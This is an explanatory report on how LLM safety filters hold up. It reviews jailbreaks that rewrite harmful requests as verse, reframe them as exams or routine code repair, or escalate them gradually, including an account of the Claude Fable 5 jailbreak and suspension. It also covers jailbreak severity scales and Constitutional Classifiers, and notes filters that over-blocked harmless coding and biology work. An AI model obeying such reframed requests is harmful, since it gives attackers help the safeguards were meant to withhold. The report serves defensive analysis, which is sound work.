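Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90. The skew of their log-odds is 0.74, so the tail is on the safe side and the target is 0.25. The average distance from the target is 0.24, nearly all of it due to the two high scores, and training pulls those down. If the scores were instead 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the target would be 0.75 and training would pull the two low scores up. That would be a mistake if the two low scores were correct, and the method cannot detect this because it follows the larger cluster.

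In the table, accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on BeaverTails, a separate set of answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

| Guard model | Flips from unsafe, before → after | Flips from safe, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
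| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

Flips from unsafe to safe became less common for every guard, but flips from safe to unsafe became more common for five of the six. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on average.

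The study's headline figure, a 58% reduction in variability, is less informative. The researchers sorted answers into confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe groups, measured the flip rate in each, and averaged the three rates with equal weight, regardless of group size. This average fell from 36.1% to 14.9% after training. But it also fell to 21.1% when they only applied temperature scaling, which divides each guard's log-odds by a constant. Temperature scaling cannot change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so that drop came only from answers moving between groups.

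### Consistent but wrong

A low flip rate doesn't make a filter accurate, since a filter that rated everything safe would have a flip rate of zero. Pinneri and Louizos came close to this problem when they used the ordinary average of the scores as the training target. The guards' scores rose and flip rates were mostly lower than with the skew-based target, but accuracy fell. The skew-based target roughly halved ShieldGemma 2B's flips from unsafe, but the model's accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from random guessing.

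Training improved some of Llama Guard 3 8B's individual ratings and seemed to worsen others. Before training, it rated two versions of a sexist remark about women and computer science as safe. Afterwards it rated both as unsafe, so its ratings were consistent both times but correct only after training. Before training it also rated "Don't let anyone in" as unsafe and the sentence about unauthorised access as safe. Afterwards it rated both as unsafe, which looks like a false alarm for the second sentence, at least out of context.

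A good test of consistency should therefore include changes that ought to alter the verdict. Otherwise, a judge that ignored the policy it was meant to apply would pass perfectly. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) built such a test for models that judge the behaviour of AI agents against a written policy, keeping the behaviour fixed and varying the policy. Rewordings that people had certified as equivalent flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' ordinary variation between runs. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32% to 71%, almost always in the expected direction.

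Stable accuracy under one kind of change is also weak evidence of good performance on new material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B varied by just one percentage point across seven wordings of the guard's instructions, but was 91% on published test prompts and 34% on 145 newly written ones. The study suggests from the first result that the guard had learned general safety concepts, but the second points to familiarity with the published prompts instead.

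Pinneri and Louizos tested whether their training carried over to styles the guards had not seen, including legal language, mock Shakespeare and pirate talk. Before training, these styles caused far more flips than ordinary paraphrases among answers the guards had confidently rated safe (49.4% compared with 0.8% for Granite Guardian 2B). For all six guards, training reduced flips among answers confidently rated unsafe. Among answers confidently rated safe, it reduced flips for three guards and increased them for the other three, so the training is only a partial defence against changes of style.

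### Harmful requests in verse

Poetry is a larger change of style than most paraphrases. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 harmful requests, written as poems in English and Italian, on 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the attempts produced a harmful answer. The tables give no rate for the same requests in prose, so this figure doesn't show how much the verse contributed. The label "Top 20" in one table may also mean that the researchers kept the most effective poems.

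In a larger test, DeepSeek-R1 turned 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons into verse. The attack success rate rose from 8.1% for the original prompts to 43.1% for the verse versions. The table shows results for some of the models and the average for all 25.

| Model | 20 handwritten poems | 1,200 plain prompts | The same prompts in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
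| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 90% | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| All 25 models | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The results vary too much between models to support the word "universal" in the study's title. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers less often to verse than to prose, and GPT-5 nano gave none to the handwritten poems. The abstract reports increases of up to 18 times, but only Qwen3 Max had an increase that large, and the average rate of harmful answers rose about fivefold. The researchers used each company's default settings and did not test separate filters, so these rates mainly reflect the models' refusal training and are indirect evidence of how a content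 filter would handle the same poems.

Three open models, all also among the 25 under test, judged every answer by majority vote. Five people labelled 600 of the answers, and the researchers report strong agreement between them and the judges. The judges were instructed to count compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so an answer could count as unsafe without being of much practical use. The scoring rule can greatly change the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks written in less widely used languages and got a success rate of 96.0% by matching keywords, but 2.7% when a model followed a published set of scoring instructions. The verse study did not rely on keywords, and the same judges marked prose and verse, so the rise from 8.1% to 43.1% is more trustworthy than either figure alone. The rise could still be overstated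 if the judges were more inclined to mark answers as harmful when the request was a poem.

### Why verse works

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), from Bisconti's group, proposes that models can understand requests in verse because their general training includes a great deal of poetry, but are less likely to refuse them because their safety training includes little.

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, looked for the features of verse that help attacks succeed. They studied one model, Qwen3-14B, on which 10.4% of attacks succeeded in prose and 46.9% in verse. Using 30 pairs of prompts, they removed poetic devices from poems and added them to prose. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful attacks into refusals, and adding it turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. But in those seven cases, rhyming had also forced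 the researchers to replace words that typically trigger a refusal. When they put the explicit vocabulary back into poems, the verdicts changed. They concluded that no single device was responsible, and that replaced vocabulary and an accumulation of unusual style worked together. Changing one device often alters several others, so the experiment can't separate these causes cleanly.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly it draws on each part of a prompt while writing. The probes could tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but were much worse at predicting whether an answer would be harmful. A defence that only detected poetry would therefore be easy to build, but it would also block harmless poems.

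Capability may matter too. In both of Bisconti and colleagues' tests, the smallest GPT-5 model resisted verse better than the other GPT-5 models, and the largest resisted it least. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in a poem, or may refuse when a message is unclear. But the differences between companies' models were much larger, so refusal training probably matters more than size.

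### Newer models

It is hard to say whether later models handle verse better. The closest evidence is *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), from the same Italian laboratory. It tested 31 models, most of them newer, on harmful prompts rewritten in five styles borrowed from literature, philosophy and theology. Plain prompts succeeded 3.8% of the time and rewritten ones about 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 9.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did worst, at 81.0%. GPT-5.4 was at 30.2%.

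The newer test is harder, so these rates don't mean that models have become worse. It combines each rewriting with a task that hides the purpose of the request, and its judges must mark doubtful answers as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.6% on converted verse and 25.5% on the humanities rewrites, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 8.9% and 55.6%. But the results suggest that some companies' newer models remain sensitive to style even though they refuse nearly all plain requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates of 0.42% to 7.63% on three recent Claude models for one-shot persuasion, a different kind of rewording.

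### Paraphrase against several checks

A filter with several checks has more than one chance to catch a paraphrased attack. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a filter that compares each request with about 2,400 known jailbreaks. If it finds no close match, a language model compares the request with summaries of 30 papers on attack methods. A final check compares the protected model's answer with about 900 stored harmful answers. When this check catches an attack the earlier ones missed, the system adds the request to its store. When the store started empty, the share of attacks detected at the input rose from 3.3% to 80% after the system had processed about 90 attacks.

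The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. One of the flagged requests asked for a day's itinerary in Rome. It resembled a travel itinerary request in a public collection of jailbreaks, although the published excerpt of that prompt also looks harmless. Checking a request takes about seven seconds and costs $0.006, and checking the answer too raises the cost to about $0.009. That is slow and expensive for a service with millions of users.

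Chang and colleagues tested the system against paraphrase using 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at an older model, ChatGLM3-6B. Another model replaced words in each prompt with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping when the prompt no longer looked similar enough to the stored jailbreaks.

| Prompts | Passed the retrieval stage | Passed both input stages | Produced a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
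| Original | not given | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Paraphrased | 16.1% (232) | 3.3% (48) | 1.4% (20) |

Paraphrasing made the attacks less successful. Fewer prompts got through the input checks, and only 20 of the 48 that did (42%) produced a harmful answer, compared with about 71% of the original prompts that got through. The size of this difference is uncertain because the sample is small. Chang and colleagues suggest that rewording a prompt to look unlike known jailbreaks may also remove the features that made it work.

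The paraphraser targeted only the retrieval stage. It received that stage's similarity score, but no feedback from the second input check or the protected model. An attacker who could learn from every stage might do considerably better. Even one who just tried both the original and the paraphrase of each prompt would succeed with between 4.9% and 6.3% of prompts, at least as many as with the originals alone. In the same study, the system caught every attack on ChatGLM3-6B that used certain fixed templates, but only 76% and 78% of attacks from two methods that refine prompts using the protected model's replies.

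The choice of target model also limits what can be concluded from the test. The researchers chose ChatGLM3-6B because its own safeguards were weak, which makes the filter's effect easier to see. A more capable model might refuse more of the paraphrased prompts, but it might also understand more of them.

There is other evidence that disguising a request can spoil the answer an attacker wants. For *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get answers they could mark objectively. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer also tend to reduce a model's capability, though *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the amount varies widely. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which tested 28 jailbreaks, found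 that the loss shrinks as models become more capable, and that Claude Opus 4.6 lost little. Operators of the strongest models therefore can't rely on a disguise to spoil the answer.

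## Requests put in a new context: the Claude Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

A user can keep a request's plain wording and change only its context, meaning who seems to be asking and why. A programmer checking their own program and a criminal hoping to break into it may send a model exactly the same request to find its security flaws. In a July 2026 post about its cybersecurity filters, Anthropic lists penetration testing, in which specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission, among the tasks that only context separates from crime. A filter can't check from the text who is doing the work or who authorised it, and a user can claim any job or permission.

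Suppose that 1,000 people send the same request and 10 of them are attackers (invented figures). A filter that reads only the text must block all of them or none. Under the formula for choosing a threshold, blocking is better only if the operator would accept more than 99 false alarms to avoid one miss. A more accurate text classifier would not help. The operator can only either estimate how much harm the answer could do or find out more about the people asking.

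### Claimed purposes and gradual escalation

MedGemma-4B is a small medical model that Google lets anyone download. According to its documentation, it should not, for example, recommend exact doses or make definite diagnoses. Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, gave the model 250 questions it was supposed to refuse, putting each question in six forms and asking each form three times. Another model judged whether each answer contained what the documentation rules out.

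Plain questions got such an answer 29.0% of the time. Presenting the question as part of a medical exam raised the rate to 53.1%, and citing a doctor's advice raised it to 43.7%. Two blunt commands to answer produced rates of 32.1% and 32.7%, and neither increase was statistically significant.

Neither of the successful framings worked on every subject. The exam framing raised the rate of definite diagnoses from 33% to 84% but had no effect on questions about skipping emergency care. Citing a doctor raised the rate on those questions from 2% to 25% but lowered it from 87% to 51% on questions about combining drugs, perhaps because asking the model whether it agreed prompted it to disagree. A filter that flagged one kind of claim would miss the other, and it would also block medical students with real exam questions.

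Buskila did not test a separate filter, so these rates reflect only the model's own refusals. They also overstate the danger, because any definite verdict on a drug combination counted against the model, even a correct warning. Three automated judges agreed on 36.1% of the answers, although Buskila reports that the framings ranked in the same order under each judge.

Context can also build up over a conversation. Kumari, in *Explained* (2026), describes Crescendo, a technique from Microsoft research published in 2024. The user begins with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the restricted subject. Microsoft said this could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. A filter that checks one message at a time is unlikely to catch this, because no message goes far beyond the one before.

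Reading the whole conversation at every turn helps, but it takes more compute. Over ten messages of equal length, the filter would read 55 messages' worth of text instead of 10, unless it stored its earlier work. A linear probe avoids most of this extra computation because the model's activations already reflect the earlier conversation. But users can start a new conversation at any time, and they can sometimes piece together an answer from parts that are harmless separately. When it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks that extend over many requests.

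Anthropic also tested long attacks by giving an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short task related to offensive cybersecurity. The attacker could restart or go back whenever the filter blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models, though most of the tasks were simple. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the system that customers use.

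### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public. Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity filters, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to secure important software. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user got a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

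Before the release, outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most harmful requests in a field, and found none. FAR.AI, a research organisation, also found none in later tests, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic said at launch that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

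Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing. The most detailed account of the next two days is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources. Amazon called administration officials about its findings on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

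The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that US rules treat giving controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

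### What each side said

The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined its legal basis, so the public knew its terms mainly from Anthropic. Anthropic said the order cited national security authorities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had issued it.

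The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* summarises the administration's side, which White House AI adviser David Sacks gave on social media. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. When the model returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

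The source at Anthropic told Axios that a national security threat was mentioned on the 1 p.m. call, but without details. That is hard to reconcile with a specific request to fix a known flaw, unless the request came in the earlier conversations. Both sides' accounts imply that Anthropic knew of the concern on Friday and did not withdraw the model voluntarily. The company told officials that the jailbreak was fairly simple and revealed no flaw in the safeguards, and that people could get the same results from other models. A source familiar with the government's thinking called the company "overly confident" and said that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

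Other claims have weaker evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The Executive Brief notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. If the suspicion was correct, the government had more reason to act urgently than the Amazon report alone would suggest.

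### How much the technique gave an attacker

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. By her account, which Kahn relays, the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to check the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair. The researchers then did manual work to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. An attacker could use the same process to find flaws, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

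Anthropic ran the report's examples on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tested on that case could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the examples used known flaws and so could not show whether the same framing would have made Fable 5 reveal flaws in harder code that the other models would have missed. Kahn points out that the jailbreak, as Moussouris described it, did not bring out the underlying model's most dangerous ability, autonomously finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them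 into an attack. But nobody has published a test of whether the technique could bring it out.

Moussouris thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. She argued that defenders need exactly this kind of help and that any attempt to block it would make the model worse for defence. About 100 security professionals, including staff of Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. Many of them probably used such models in their work, so they had an interest in the outcome as well as expertise.

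Not everyone outside the government sided with Anthropic. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an article in AI Frontiers, cites the Fable 5 case and argues that even a limited jailbreak is dangerous in a high-risk field. An administration official told Axios that models below the level of Mythos did not count as national security threats. On that view, the capability of the model behind the filter mattered most, and one failure cast doubt on the rest of the filter. Anthropic replied that the failure came at the edge of what the filter blocked, far from the dangerous abilities.

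Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That assessment seems inconsistent with the department's decision to restrict the model, though the tests may have come after that decision.

### Four categories of use

To decide what Fable 5's filters should block, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

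| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until the company can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
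| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, repairing flaws that someone has already identified | Allow |

An ability is "dual use" if it helps both attackers and defenders. Some prohibited tasks also have defensive uses, but Anthropic judges that they help attackers far more than defenders.

A request to repair a program can fall into three of these categories, depending on the code. Repairing an identified flaw is benign, finding one that other tools would find is low-risk, and finding one that only Fable 5 could find is high-risk. An input filter would have to estimate how hard the flaws are to find before anyone has found them. A filter that reads the answer has more information, but the boundary between low and high risk still depends on what competing models can do, which changes with every release.

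### The safety margin and the new classifier

The safety margin gives the filters some protection from jailbreaks as well as ordinary mistakes. In an example with invented numbers, a filter scores requests from 0 to 1, and most harmful requests score above 0.7. A new framing lowers any request's score by 0.2, so a harmful request that would have scored 0.8 now scores 0.6. It gets through if the filter blocks above 0.7, but not if the filter blocks above 0.4. At the lower threshold, the framing gets through only requests that would have scored between 0.4 and 0.6, most of which are harmless. The protection ends when a framing lowers scores by more than the width of the margin, which is 0.3 here. Lowering the score by 0.5 would get the harmful request past either threshold.

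Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they get the model to do. A minor jailbreak works only on requests inside the margin, or sometimes on the ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak obtains a whole class of them. The company classified the Amazon technique, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, as minor.

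Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It didn't publish the number or variety of attempts behind this figure. The figure also covers only the specific technique in the report, and rewording a request often changes a filter's verdict. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that blocking the technique would make the model less useful to legitimate programmers, though she was wrong that nobody could block it, at least in its original form.

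Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocked, but *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), gives some evidence of the effect. When Fable 5 returned in July, users complained that it had become less capable. An outside benchmarking firm found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic published Terminal-Bench scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on this test of command-line work because of its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The share of tasks diverted may have been larger than this gap, since the weaker model would have completed some of them correctly.

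Another blogger, thezvi, defended the wide margin in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that users should compare Fable 5 with the models they would otherwise have had. Its filters sent users back to Opus about 5% of the time. Without filters that strict, Anthropic might not have released the model, and they would have used Opus all the time. This is a good argument for launching with a wide margin, but it weakens as the developer gains time to improve the classifier.

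### Narrowing the filters

Biology has the same problem as cybersecurity. Developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, had to isolate the toxic parts of a snake venom. To narrow the biology filter in August, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, described harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained it. This update cut diversions by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model after the update, even when they came from professional researchers.

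The improvement therefore came on requests that can be told apart by their text. A better classifier can learn to separate a patient's question about a blood test from a request to design a molecule. But a drug developer and a weapons programme may ask for the same molecular design, and retraining can't teach a classifier to tell those requests apart.

The filters became less intrusive over the autumn, after complaints from customers. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. With Fable 5.1, released in September, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and remains the current version in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's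 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology.

Two successive cuts of 60% would leave about a sixth of the summer's cybersecurity blocks. This estimate is rough because the first figure applied to some users' sessions and the second to early testing of the new model. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but confirming this would require miss rates for each version. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. The safeguards also check for patterns of misuse across several requests, which is necessary to defend against gradual escalation.

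### Verified access

The remaining option is to find out who is asking. In the earlier example with 1,000 identical requests, suppose the operator can verify 900 of the 990 defenders and none of the attackers. If it answers those 900 and blocks the rest, it blocks 90 defenders and 10 attackers, or 9 defenders for each attacker, compared with 99 before. All of the improvement comes from information outside the message, since the classifier is the same.

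Anthropic already did this on a small scale with Mythos 5 and Project Glasswing, and it announced wider programmes at the June launch. By the time Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations could apply for Mythos through either a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. Some customers outside the cybersecurity programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic verifies less about these users, but the product limits what they can do with the model. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

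Verification also has weaknesses. A criminal may steal a verified account, and an employee of a verified organisation may misuse one. Confirming that someone is a professional penetration tester doesn't show that a system's owner has agreed to a test. The people who find it hardest to prove their credentials, such as independent researchers, may have good reasons for asking. The suspension also exposed a practical limit. The order concerned only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because Anthropic had never needed to establish its users' nationality.

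### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to judge how serious the Amazon technique was. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that this gap was predictable. CVSS is the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities. Traditional cybersecurity took two decades to learn that when a kind of security problem will never go away completely, organisations need a common measure of severity to decide what to fix first.

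In July, Anthropic published a draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with its Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below it. The reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If it is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.
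- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, can score zero.

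Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak that takes great skill to operate might therefore still give a professional hacker something valuable.

The reviewer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. A reviewer may raise this level but not lower it, which makes it harder for a company to play down an awkward finding. Reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to need a response by itself, and a technique that exploits a basic ability and will take a long time to block.

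Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that made a model find it would have produced a considerable capability gain. The same output today would produce no gain, because every security scanner already detects the flaw, and the level would drop to CJS-0. The floor does not prevent this drop, because it limits a reviewer's discretion only within one assessment, and the later assessment starts from a new baseline.

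On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would probably also have been rated CJS-0, since weaker models could produce everything in the report. How easy it was to find and use would not have changed that rating. But Moussouris thought nobody could really fix it, and the lack of a quick fix is one of the listed reasons for raising a level. A reviewer could also have reached a higher score by measuring capability gain by what Fable 5 might find in harder code. The scale would have made the disagreement between Anthropic and the government more precise, but might not have settled it.

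### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that it strongly resembles Anthropic's draft but reports finding no confirmation that the company helped write it. The framework scores four factors from 0 to 3. The first two in the table measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood.

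| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

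The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero isn't necessarily harmless and that ordinary security practices should deal with it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

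Both versions depend heavily on a moving baseline, which makes sense when a developer has to choose which of its own jailbreaks to fix first but is less suitable for judging whether the public is safe. If five companies' models could all write the same exploit after a jailbreak, each company could point to the other four and give its own jailbreak a low score, even though attackers would have more ways to get the exploit. Anthropic's emphasis on help for experts has a similar effect, because a technique that gives thousands of novices an ability experts already have may score low on capability gain and still cause a great deal of damage.

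The AI Frontiers article's concern about narrow jailbreaks applies to the breadth score in Anthropic's draft, which gives no points to a technique that works on one vulnerability, even if that vulnerability is in software that hospitals or banks depend on. The draft lets the reviewer raise the final level to correct for this, but the result then depends on judgement in the cases where a standard would be most useful. Neither scheme settles who should do the scoring. A developer has the best access to its own model but also the strongest interest in a low score. Outside researchers often lack that access and, AI Frontiers argues, good channels for reporting what they find. Anthropic has since opened a public programme for researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it promised a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

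## Constitutional Classifiers: split requests and coded answers

The filters on Claude Fable 5 extend Constitutional Classifiers, a system Anthropic introduced in January 2025 to keep its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers later got past it by splitting a request among harmless material, or by having the model write its answer in a form that made sense only alongside the request. Anthropic's redesign, published in January 2026, counters both methods by reading the request and the answer together, and it costs far less to run.

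### The system of January 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person would need detailed answers to nearly every question and couldn't check them for mistakes. A trick that works on one question in ten would be of little use to them.

The system starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed entries reduce wrongful blocking by giving the filters examples of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

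Anthropic turned the list into synthetic training data, meaning examples that a model writes instead of people:

1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removed any examples in which the first had refused anyway.
3. Programs translated and paraphrased the examples and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks.
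4. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreaks invented new ones.

The company added harmless material from outside contractors to reduce false alarms. If a new danger emerges, it can add an entry to the list and generate examples, which is faster than collecting them by hand.

Anthropic used this data to train two guard models. The input filter read the user's whole request. The output filter read only the answer, without the request. After each token the model wrote, this filter estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore watch an answer appear without waiting for a check at the end.

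The published results come from two versions. Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offered rewards of up to $15,000, and counted 183 active participants. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to succeed, but a software bug had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter flagged an answer.

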